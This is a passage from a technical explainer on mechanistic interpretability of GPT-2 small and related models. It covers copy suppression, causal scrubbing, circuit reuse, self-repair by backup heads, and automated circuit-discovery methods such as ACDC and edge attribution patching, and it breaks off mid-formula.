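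On the name task, the name movers predict "Mary", which appears earlier in the prompt, so head 10.7 attends to that token and lowers its logit. This behaviour would be one instance of a general rule.

The claims in steps 2 and 3 about the head's QK and OV matrices can be checked for every token in the vocabulary without running any prompts. To represent each token as a vector for this check, McDougall and colleagues use the output of MLP 0 when that layer receives only that token, rather than the token's embedding. They found that GPT-2 small predicts about as well when the raw embedding is subtracted from the stream after that layer. Its average loss, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly from 3.047 to 3.044.

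Write e(t) for this vector for token t, and u(s) for the row of the output matrix that belongs to token s. Ignoring layer normalisation and constant terms, the two quantities to check are:

effect on the logit of s when the head attends to t = u(s) · W_OV e(t)

attention score for t when the model is predicting s = u(s) · W_QK e(t)

If the head suppresses whatever it attends to, the first quantity should be strongly negative when s and t are the same token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten out of 50,257 that fell the most. Many of the exceptions were function words, such as "of" and "the".

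If the head attends to the token that the model is predicting, the second quantity should be largest when s and t match. It was for 95.72% of tokens. However, GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and outputs, so a head that looks for an earlier copy of the current token might also pass this test. McDougall and colleagues therefore replaced u(s) with e(s), which represents a token that is present rather than predicted. The matching token then ranked much lower. Head 3.0, a duplicate token head in the name task, showed the opposite pattern.

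These percentages describe idealised inputs that each contain information about a single token, but the stream in real text contains much more. McDougall and colleagues took the tokens that head 10.7 attended to most in the cases where it helped most, and reduced the information at each one to its e(t). Attention fell by a median of 0.09, compared with an average of 0.21, so the head also uses information that the weight test leaves out.

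Researchers can also define a function first, then test each head's weights for it. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "2" into "3". They passed each token through the embedding, MLP 0, the head's OV matrix and the output matrix. A head succeeded on a token if the correct next item scored higher than every other item in the sequence. They called it a successor head if it succeeded on more than half the tokens, which came from eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters. This test measures what a head would write if it attended to the token, but not whether it does.

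### Removing everything except the supposed function

The weight tests leave open how much of head 10.7's behaviour copy suppression explains. McDougall and colleagues measured this on OpenWebText, an open copy of the kind of web text GPT-2 was trained on. They removed everything from the head's output that their account did not include:

1. Split the head's output at each position into one vector for each earlier token it attends to.
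2. Use the logit lens to find which of those tokens the model is already predicting. Keep the vectors from the top 5% and replace the rest with their averages.
3. From each vector that remains, keep only the part that lies along the output row of its own token, and only if that part lowers the token's logit.

After "All's fair in love and", this keeps the part of the output that lowers "love" and discards, for instance, anything the head contributes to the logit of "war". The researchers then compared the resulting predictions with those they got by mean-ablating the head's direct effect on the logits:

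share explained = 1 − (KL divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (KL divergence with the whole direct effect ablated)

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, and restricting only which tokens it reads from gave 95.2%. In the 1% of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most, copy suppression explained 88.1% of the effect.

Many other heads in the last three layers also scored above 50% on this kind of test, although head 10.7 scored highest, so the 76.9% should not be compared with zero. The result also depends on the measure, since copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's net effect on the model's loss but only 45% when the researchers ignored the sign of each change. The head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, so many errors in the account cancel out in the net figure.

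The test also keeps the head's real attention weights for the tokens it retains, so it doesn't check what determines how strongly the head attends to them. In a stricter version, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each token using only how strongly the stream predicted that token. This explained 25% of the effect. They raised that to 61% by including related word forms, such as "prison" for "prisons", and by fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. There is therefore good evidence that copy suppression is the head's main direct effect, but the account doesn't fully explain when the head acts or how strongly.

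The general rule also made a prediction about the name task. If head 10.7 attends to "Mary" because the name movers predict it, then removing their signal should remove the preference. The researchers replaced what the head received from the name movers with activations from three-name prompts. Its attention to "Mary" then exceeded its attention to the first "John" by only 0.08 on average. For head 11.10, the other negative name mover, the difference was 0.0006. (Copy suppression also partly explains why the model can compensate when researchers remove the name movers.)

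### Swapping inputs that should be interchangeable

Copy suppression is a claim about one head, whereas a hypothesis about a whole circuit also specifies what each part computes and which other parts it uses. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues did their study, describes a way to test all these claims at once. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small program and matches each step to a part of the model. If a part computes only what its step describes, its outputs on any two inputs that give the same value at that step should be interchangeable.

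Suppose a model takes three numbers and returns True or False. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and part D returns True if either check succeeds. Part C and the third number are supposed to be irrelevant. Starting from the input (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is True, the procedure is:

1. For D, draw a random input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4). On this input, A's check succeeds and B's fails.
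2. For A, draw an input whose first number is above 3, such as (6, 1, 2). Take the first number from it and the other two from any input.
3. For B, draw an input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (1, 2, 9). Take the second number from it and the other two from any input.
4. For C, draw any input at all.
5. Run D on the resulting outputs of A, B and C, and compare the answer with True.

The procedure repeats this for many starting inputs and measures the average loss. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should stay close to the original model's. If A also depends on the third number, the swaps will scramble that information and the loss will probably rise.

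Redwood Research used the method to improve a hypothesis about induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. In the simplest version, the induction head matches one earlier token and copies what followed it, as in the "Dursley" example. With everything else scrambled, this version recovered only 35% of the model's performance on text where induction is likely to help. The researchers then revised the hypothesis to let the head match three consecutive tokens, let its queries and values use more of the first layer's output, and treat three first-layer heads separately. This version recovered 86%.

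More detailed claims usually score lower because they permit more swaps. Redwood Research also studied a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. A hypothesis that specified the inputs of two important heads recovered 88%, and one that specified the inputs of a third head recovered 84%. A hypothesis that combined both claims recovered 72%. A vague hypothesis can score higher than a more informative one, so a score is hard to judge without knowing how specific the hypothesis was.

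A high score can still be misleading. The method can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset, such as being the repeated name and being the subject of the last clause. It can also overrate a hypothesis that leaves out parts that work against the behaviour. If a hypothesis about the name task excludes the negative name movers as irrelevant, the procedure scrambles their input, which may raise the score and hide what the hypothesis fails to explain.

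Causal scrubbing is closely related to interchange interventions, in which a researcher also copies an activation from one input to another but predicts how the answer should change. In the toy model, the input (1, 2, 9) gives False. Under the hypothesis, replacing A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4) should change the answer to True. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because A's check gives different results on the two inputs. The experiment that reversed the position signal in the name task worked like an interchange intervention, since it made the model prefer "John".

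Interchange interventions belong to a theory called causal abstraction, which defines when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network. The two approaches sometimes differ on which hypotheses to accept. Researchers have to supply the hypotheses for both, and Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that those who test the wrong ones can miss the network's actual structure.

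Researchers did not widely adopt causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the original post, said in its comments that the work's core contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led the team to abandon the field a few months later. By his account, the team's own results on the name task were mediocre. He believes that no one has produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Another researcher replied that the method had worked reasonably well on many toy models, including one trained on modular arithmetic.

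### Predicting a new failure

An account of a mechanism should also predict how the model behaves on new kinds of prompt. If GPT-2 small identifies the name to avoid because it is repeated, then repeating the right name as well should cause more errors. For this reason, Wang and colleagues added the sentence "Mary had a good day" to prompts where Mary was the right answer. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. The sentence about Mary also lowered the probability of the right name from 49% to 36%, while the one about John raised it to 59%.

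The result also shows that the three-step procedure is incomplete. Both names occur twice, so the procedure, taken literally, would drop both and do no better than chance. But the model still gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on more than three quarters of the prompts, so it must have used other information.

Wang and colleagues caution that the prompts are so simple that someone could, with enough effort, have found them without knowing the circuit. They also say they don't fully understand what happens inside the model on these prompts. The steering heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which neither the original prompts nor the three-name prompts could have revealed. The experiment therefore supports the broad claim about repetition more than the detailed account of the heads.

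### A third circuit: acronyms

García-Carrasco and colleagues used several of these tests to explain how GPT-2 small completes "The Cane Knee Lender (CK" with "L". They first patched in activations from prompts with a different current word, such as "Tandem" instead of "Lender". Heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 mattered for all three letters of the acronym. At the last position, these heads generally attend more to the capital letter of the current word than to the other capitals, so the researchers called them letter movers. Patching the MLP layers had little effect.

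The letter movers also need information about which word comes next. The model gets this from the acronym letters already in the prompt, since changing them lowered the score considerably. It also has a weaker route through the earlier words. Heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11, which attend roughly to the previous token, pass information from one word's capital letter to the next. Heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 then move it to the last position. Since 8.11 and 10.10 are also letter movers, the circuit has eight heads in total.

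The OV matrices support the idea that the letter movers copy letters. When these heads attend to a capital letter with a space before it, as at the start of "Lender", they raise the logit of the same letter without the space. The pattern was clear only when the researchers added up all four heads, and it was faint for head 8.11, the most important of them, on its own. The weights are therefore stronger evidence that the group copies letters than that each head does.

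Before the model has written any letters, it has to find the first word some other way. García-Carrasco and colleagues expected the letter movers to use the position embeddings. They swapped them between the capital letters of the first and third words, but the letter movers' attention hardly changed.

They then tested a less obvious source of positional information. The causal mask lets a head attend only to the current and earlier positions, so later tokens have more places to attend to and generally give less attention to the first token of the sequence. The amount of attention a head gives to that first token can therefore carry information about a token's position to later heads.

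To test this, the researchers swapped the attention from the first and third words' capital letters to the first token in every head where this swap had lowered the score by at least 1%. Head 8.11's attention changed much more than it had when they swapped the position embeddings. With both swaps together, the head typically attended to the third word instead of the first for the acronym's first letter.

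The effect was largest for the first letter, as expected, because the model can use the letters already written to find the later ones. But swapping neighbouring words, such as the first and second, had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that neighbouring words attend to the first token by amounts too similar for the swap to matter. If so, it is unclear how the signal helps the model tell neighbouring words apart.

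When García-Carrasco and colleagues mean-ablated the other 136 heads, the remaining eight matched or slightly exceeded the full model's score. The means were taken over the acronym prompts themselves, so the ablated heads could still supply any information that was the same in every prompt, including the positions of the words. The test is therefore weak evidence that the eight heads find the right word without help.

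### The same heads in different circuits

Many of these heads appear in more than one circuit. The table shows examples, including some from the weekday task, in which the model completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is".

| Head | Name task | Year task | Acronym task | Weekday task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | previous token | – | roughly previous token | – |
| 5.5 | induction | carries the start year | – | – |
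| 5.8 | fuzzy induction | – | carries information about earlier words | – |
| 6.9 | induction | carries the start year | – | copies the day |
| 8.11 | – | carries the start year | copies the letter | – |
| 9.1 | – | carries the start year | – | raises the next day |
| 9.9 | name mover | – | letter mover | – |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | – | letter mover | – |

Five of the eight acronym heads are also in the name circuit. Eight heads drawn at random would include 1.4 heads from that circuit on average, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance. The year circuit shares two of its seven heads with the name circuit, compared with 1.3 expected by chance.

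A head can have different labels on different tasks but do the same thing on each. Head 9.9 copies names in one task and letters in another, so "copies what it attends to" might describe it better than either label. But matching labels are weak evidence that two heads work the same way. Heads 8.11 and 6.9 both carry the start year in the year task, and checking whether they do it the same way would require examining their weights or their outputs on other text.

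Head 9.1 seems to have a more specific function, which is to promote the next item in a sequence. Gould and colleagues found that it was the only head whose output ranked the right day above the other six on all seven weekday prompts. It did the same for 11 of 12 months. In a stripped-down model that forced the head to attend to a given number, the next number was the top prediction for 83 of the first 100. This may explain why head 9.1 also affects the year task directly. After "32", a head that adds one would make "33" more likely, and "33" is a correct answer. One could test this by checking whether the head's output on year prompts favours "33" over "32".

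The best evidence that the model reuses a mechanism, not just individual heads, comes from GPT-2 medium. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the name task with a task about coloured objects. In the second task, the model reads a list such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must give the pencil's colour. They used the larger model because GPT-2 small does poorly on the colour task. Of the 32 heads that mattered for either task, 25 (78%) mattered for both.

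In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late heads copy an answer, but the heads in between differ. In the name task, three steering heads direct the copying heads' attention away from the wrong name. In the colour task, three other heads pass on which object the question is about. The steering heads are active in the colour task too, but they attend to all the colours without favouring the wrong ones, so they don't help. GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

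Merullo and colleagues predicted that the model would do better on the colour task if the steering heads behaved as they do in the name task. To test this, they forced the three steering heads and one negative name mover to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the steering heads raised it to 81.5%, and the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the name circuit. This shows that the connection between the steering and copying heads also works on a very different kind of prompt. It isn't a way to make the model better at the task, because the researchers had to know the right answer to choose where the heads should attend.

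Merullo and colleagues also warn that circuits don't always overlap this much. They say the year circuit shares essentially no heads or behaviours with the name circuit in GPT-2 small, although the published lists share heads 5.5 and 6.9. These are induction heads, which attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. In the year task, the last token is "17" and the earlier "17" is followed by "32", so the heads attend directly to the start year. In the name task, they attend to "went", and the steering heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". The induction heads may follow the same rule in both tasks, but later components use their output for completely different purposes.

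## When other parts take over for the ones removed

When Wang and colleagues ablated heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together, GPT-2 small's logit difference on the name task fell by only 5%, even though these heads copy the right name to the output. They then repeated the path patching to the logits with the three heads removed, and found that other late heads now pushed the output strongly toward the right name. They classed the eight strongest heads that had no other role in the circuit as backup name movers.

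Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and its size varies with the set-up. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the same three heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, and the direct contribution of the eight backup heads roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68.

### What the backups do when nothing is missing

Wang and colleagues also looked at how the eight heads behave while the name movers are in place:

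| Heads | Behaviour in the intact model |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | much like the name movers |
| 10.2, 11.9 | attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | attends more to the first "John", and copies it |
| 9.7 | attends to the second "John", and seems to copy the subjects of clauses |

Heads 11.2 and 9.7 therefore favour the wrong name until the name movers are removed. The group as a whole is also active before then, since 0.57 is more than a fifth of the intact model's score in the experiment by Gong and colleagues. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) also reports that the backups sometimes copy names in more general text with nothing ablated. "Backup" describes what these heads do after one particular removal, and they may have other uses at other times.

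### Why removing one part at a time misleads

Ablating a component measures the damage that remains after later components have adjusted. The name movers look unimportant because the backups make up for them, and the backups look less important than they are because the name movers are still working. This resembles the OR example, in which neither input is necessary on its own. Gong and colleagues found that removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

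Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace the problem to the patching score, which includes both a component's own effect and a term for how much that effect depends on the state of other components. In the name circuit, this term hides some components and inflates the scores of others. They also find that changing the estimator or the size of the pieces fails in predictable ways.

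Path patching avoids part of the problem because it freezes the backup heads, so they can't compensate and the name movers are easy to identify. But freezing also keeps the backups at their modest normal outputs, so Wang and colleagues had to remove the name movers before they could find the backups.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried that this will hinder the search for circuits. A search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair. This argument is weaker for the name task, where the repair was almost complete. A search could also misclassify components near the cutoff, because the amount of repair differs between heads.

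### Three sources of repair

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the right token's logit with the drop in that logit after the head is ablated. If the head contributed 0.5 and the logit falls by 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3.

Some of this repair comes from suppression switching off. Suppose an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first also removes the second's reason to act, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, although nothing has taken over the first component's job. In the name task, the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10 respond to the name movers in this way. McDougall and colleagues added up the changes in direct contribution across all the later heads and attributed 39% of the total to these two. (Their text describes removing all three name movers, but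 the caption of the corresponding plot mentions only those in layer 9.)

MLP neurons can also compensate for a removed head. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, a small number of neurons in the last MLP layer often accounted for much of the repair, mostly by suppressing the correct token less. The neurons varied from prompt to prompt. Among the tokens with the most repair, no neuron was one of the top ten contributors for more than 16%.

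The backup heads work differently because they start copying the name. McDougall and colleagues combined each name mover's OV matrix with the QK matrices of later heads and tested the result on 141 names. When a name mover copies a name, its output makes the negative heads attend more to that name and the backup heads attend less. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to "Mary".

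The signal in the name movers' output that suppresses the backups must lie mostly outside the direction that predicts "Mary", which is that token's row in the output matrix. When McDougall and colleagues removed this direction from the change that reached the later heads' queries, most of the backups responded about as strongly as before. None of these studies has decoded the rest of the output, so it is unclear what the signal is.

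Layer normalisation is a third source, and it involves no response from any head or neuron. The model divides the final vector by its spread, s. A head that strongly predicts the right token usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so ablating it tends to shrink the vector. The spread falls to a smaller value, s′, and everything that remains is scaled up. If no later component changes its output, then:

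change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in the head's direct contribution

If the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 and the ratio s/s′ is 1.02, then the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66% of these tokens with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across several models, they estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct contribution. The figure is rough because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to stop extreme values from dominating the average. They also describe it in places as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different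 quantity.

Rescaling does not explain the backups in the name task. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalisation at its original values, the backup heads' importance still grew about 80% as much, while the growth for other heads mostly disappeared. The precautions Rushing and Nanda suggest include freezing the normalisation this way and avoiding zero ablation.

### Larger models and the dropout explanation

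Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. A model trained this way has to work with some activations missing, so it might learn backup components.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers. They expected ablating a layer to have at least as large an effect as the layer's direct contribution, because it should also disrupt whatever used the layer's output. For most layers and prompts, the effect was smaller. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution. They named this effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut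 off.

The repair was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Later attention layers and late MLP layers both contributed. The late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's top prediction, and they did so less after the ablation. By layer 23 of 32, this weaker suppression accounted for almost all of the response.

Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. It could still strengthen the effect in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI trained with dropout. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which had no dropout, but these models also use separate matrices for embeddings and outputs, so the lack of dropout may not be the cause. Training the same model with and without dropout would be a better test.

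McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component and so favour models that still work when one fails. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers do similar work, each refining the current guess at the next token. If an early head fails to copy the name, the information that a name is needed stays in the residual stream, and a later head can act on it. In support, they report that when they fed the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began copying names. The idea may not apply to every head, because previous-token and induction heads don't seem to get repaired, though Rushing and Nanda call this observation anecdotal.

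### Looking for backups on purpose

Gong and colleagues used self-repair to search for backup heads. They ablated each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A published backup outranked another randomly chosen head 94.1% of the time, compared with 60.3% when they ranked heads by single ablation. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was only about 40%, so the method depends on which heads are removed, not just on the amount of damage.

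The high score is less surprising than it looks, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups in much the same way, by testing heads after removing the name movers. A test of the repair itself is more informative. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze eight heads at their original outputs so that they couldn't compensate. Freezing the published backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the method's own top eight lowered it by 0.90. The published list therefore leaves out heads that do some of the repair. (Wang and colleagues devised a completeness test to detect omissions of this kind.)

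This approach works only if the researcher already knows which heads to remove first. The rankings correlated only weakly with measured repair on other groups of heads and a second task, with an average correlation of 0.123.

### Holding later heads at their original outputs

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid choosing a main group in advance by borrowing a solution from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without her throw shows no effect. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws.

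For a model, this means holding some of the later heads at their original outputs while testing an earlier group:

effect with later heads held = score on the original prompt − score with the tested group taken from the contrast prompt and the held heads kept at their original outputs

In the name task, this raised the name movers' effect from 0.14 to 1.16, while the backups' effect fell from 0.74 to 0.60, leaving the name movers with the larger effect. On these figures, compensation had hidden 88% of the name movers' effect.

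Both figures for the name movers are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.14 estimates how much the model would lose if someone disabled the name movers. The 1.16 is closer to how much they contribute in a normal run. However, it comes from a state the model would never reach on its own, where the name movers have changed but some later heads behave as if they hadn't.

Researchers rarely know which heads to hold fixed, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average the effect of patching over many random choices. In each trial, they patch one set of heads, hold some of the later ones fixed, and let the rest recompute. They call the average the witness-integrated set effect, or WISE, where a "witness" is a component held fixed. To score a single head, they compare trials in which they patched it with trials in which they patched a set of the same size without it. They match the sizes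 because patching a larger set usually does more damage.

This takes too many runs on a large model, so they also built JuntaLearner, which uses gradients to learn which sets are worth testing. It starts with large sets, which can include a head and its backup together, and moves to smaller ones to tell the members apart. The standard set sizes for GPT-2 small are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1. JuntaLearner then ranks all 144 heads, and a researcher can take a circuit of any size from the ranking.

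### Necessity and damage to other tasks

Vaidyanathan and colleagues judge such a circuit partly by what happens when they patch it with contrast activations. Their measure of necessity, "kill", compares the damage with that from patching every head:

kill = (original score − score with the circuit patched) / (original score − score with all heads patched)

A high kill value could mean that the circuit contains heads that almost every task depends on, so their second measure, "net", subtracts the average damage to other tasks. It caps kill at 1 and counts an improvement on another task as zero damage. If patching a name-task circuit gives a kill of 0.9 on that task and 0.3, 0 and −0.2 on three others, the average damage is 0.1 and the net score is 0.8. They then average each measure over circuits of different sizes, giving small circuits more weight, and call the result the circuit recognition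 score.

The net score exposes a problem that the kill score misses. On Qwen3-1.7B, a gradient-based method matched the best kill scores on four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three because it kept choosing the same heads for different tasks. Yet the net score can also penalise a correct circuit. Induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 belong to the name circuit, and one of the comparison tasks is induction. If the model really reuses those heads, patching the name circuit should damage performance on that task too. The net score therefore depends on which other tasks the researchers include.

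JuntaLearner's advantage over testing heads one at a time is small so far. Across five tasks and three models, with one setting per model, it averaged 0.65 for kill and 0.48 for net, compared with 0.64 and 0.47 for ordinary single-head patching. Choosing the best setting for each task and measure raised JuntaLearner's averages to 0.67 and 0.54, but choosing settings after seeing the results overstates its performance. On GPT-2 small, the two methods scored within a few hundredths of each other in nearly every comparison.

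Holding later heads reversed the order of the two groups in the name task but did not improve the rankings on GPT-2 small. Holding all the eligible heads lowered kill, net and faithfulness (how well the circuit performs alone) on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-1.7B it raised net but lowered the other two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues have no settled explanation. One possibility is that the rest of the model can respond freely when kill is measured, so a circuit scores well only if it includes the backups as well as the name movers. Holding the backups in place during the search makes finding them less important. Starting with large sets improved all three measures on every model.

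The method also takes two to eight times as long as single-head patching on the two smaller models. It saves time only on Llama-3.1-8B, where the slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes instead of 97. The main experiments cover only attention heads, so they don't show how MLP layers compensate, although McGrath and colleagues found that MLP layers did most of the repair late in their model.

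## Letting software search for the circuit

Tracing the name circuit took Wang and colleagues tens of thousands of runs, and at each stage they had to decide which heads to follow next. Software can now do this search. A researcher supplies prompts, contrast prompts and a score, and the program returns a list of edges. Researchers still have to work out separately what the components compute.

### ACDC

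Conmy and colleagues designed ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, to copy the way researchers trace a circuit by hand. It starts with the full graph of about 32,000 edges and works from the output back to the embeddings:

1. Take the next component, starting with the output, and go through the edges that enter it one at a time.
2. Cut the edge temporarily by giving the receiving component the sender's output from the contrast prompt. Leave all earlier cuts in place.
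3. Make the cut permanent if the KL divergence from the full model's predictions rises by less than a threshold, τ. Otherwise restore the edge.
4. Move to the next component after testing every edge that enters this one.

With G for the full model and H for the graph so far, ACDC cuts an edge if:

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

The remaining edges form the circuit. Because the cuts accumulate, ACDC tests most edges in a model that is missing many others, whereas path patching tests each connection in an otherwise intact model.

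All 68 edges that ACDC kept on the year task belong to the published circuit, and they cover all five of its component types. Conmy and colleagues had to translate the published description into edges themselves, mostly by connecting every member of one group to every member of the next, which gave 262. ACDC found only about a quarter of these, though some of those 262 may not matter.

On the name task, an eight-minute run found nine heads, all among the published 26. It missed the negative name movers. A much lower threshold recovered them, but the resulting circuit had 443 edges and included heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

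Researchers tracing the pronoun task used ACDC as a starting point. For "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model completes with "he", its output singled out MLP 7 at the position of "is". It also suggested that heads 4.3 and 6.0 bring information from the name to that position. The researchers then checked in ordinary runs that these heads attend to the name.

### How the settings change ACDC's answer

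Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and scored how well ACDC separated the edges of the published circuits from all other edges. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives about 0.5.

| Score | Replacement for a cut edge | Name task | Year task |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | contrast prompt | 0.869 | 0.853 |
| KL divergence | zero | 0.539 | 0.701 |
| Task score | contrast prompt | 0.589 | 0.461 |
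| Task score | zero | 0.447 | 0.491 |

The run that found the 68 edges used the task score (probability difference) with a threshold of 0.01585. Across all thresholds, searching with that score did no better than guessing on this task, so the good result doesn't hold at other thresholds. KL divergence was the most reliable score overall, though not on every task.

The best replacement value for a cut edge also depends on the task. On two tiny transformers built to carry out a known program, ACDC found the exact circuit when it set cut edges to zero, but did poorly when it used values from contrast prompts.

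The order in which ACDC tests heads also affects which ones it keeps. In a toy model where an MLP layer computes the OR of two heads, ACDC cuts whichever head it tests first, because the other is enough, and then has to keep the other. The same problem arises in a real model with backup heads. On an induction task in a small model, Conmy and colleagues got better results by reversing the order in which they tested the heads within each layer.

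### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate called edge attribution patching (EAP). Let e be the vector that an edge carries and L the score. If the change in e is small, the change in L is roughly the change in e multiplied by the slope of L:

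L(contrast e) − L(original e) ≈ (contrast e − original e) · ∂L/∂e

This is a first-order estimate, which means that it treats the score as a straight line. Three passes through the model supply everything it needs:

1. Run the model forward on the contrast prompt and store every component's output.
2. Run it forward on the original prompt and store the outputs again.
3. Run it backward from the score, as in training, to get the gradient at every component's input.

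A component's input is the sum of the edges that enter it, so a small change has the same effect on the score whichever edge it arrives by. One gradient therefore serves all the edges into a component. For an edge from u to v:

EAP score = (contrast output of u − original output of u) · gradient at v's input

Scoring 32,000 edges then takes 32,000 dot products instead of 32,000 runs of the model. The researcher keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores, because a negative name mover's edges also belong in the circuit.

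EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. But its estimates of patching effects were poor. On the third task, completing Python documentation in a four-layer model, they explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest. ACDC tests each edge once, so the compute it needs grows with the number of edges, not exponentially with the number of nodes as their paper claims.

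EAP also can't use KL divergence. On the original prompt, the unaltered model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero and every edge scores zero.

### When the slope is flat

A zero slope can also occur with other scores. Consider a function that rises until its input reaches 1 and then stays level:

f(z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose f(z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z), where z is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. Patching in the contrast value lowers f from 1 to 0. But f is flat at z = 2, so edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses the slope at the original prompt, gives the edge a score of zero. Using the slope at the contrast prompt instead would give −2, twice the real effect.

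Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, corrected for this by averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts. Their method is called EAP-IG, after the integrated gradients technique it borrows. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in m steps and runs the model on each blend:

EAP-IG score = (c_u − o_u) · (1/m) × sum over k = 1 to m of ∇_v L(x_c + (k/m)(x_o − x_c))

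Here o_u and c_u are the outputs of u on the original and contrast prompts, x_o and x_c are the two prompts' embeddings, and ∇_v L is the gradient at v's input. Five steps are usually enough, so the method takes about five times as long as EAP. It can also use KL divergence, because the slope is no longer zero at the blended points.

The table shows each method applied to f. In the last column, z is the sum of two inputs, x and y, which are both 1 on the original prompt and both 0 on the contrast prompt. This is the OR function that Conmy and colleagues used in their toy model.

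| Method | Score for z | Score for x, and likewise y |
|---|---|---|
| Actually patching that input | −1 | 0 |
| EAP | 0 | 0 |
| EAP-IG with five steps | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| EAP-IG with very many steps | −1 | −0.5 |

For z, EAP-IG comes close to the real effect of patching. For x and y it differs from the real effect, but usefully, because it gives both inputs to the OR some credit. It can do this because the blended prompts change both inputs together, while patching changes one at a time. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG can find good circuits without being a consistently more accurate estimate of patching, and this difference may be part of the reason.

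They compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had about 1,000 edges, because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to MLP 0 too low. EAP-IG kept that edge. On the name task, circuits from both methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by real patching passed 80%.

### Learning which edges to keep

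EAP and EAP-IG give each edge its own score, although an edge's importance can depend on which others are present. (JuntaLearner addresses the same problem.) Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead choose all the edges together. They leave the model's weights fixed and give each edge a mask, a number from 0 to 1 that controls how much of the original signal passes through. The input to component i becomes:

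sum over earlier components j of [mask_ji × (original output of j) + (1 − mask_ji) × (contrast output of j)]

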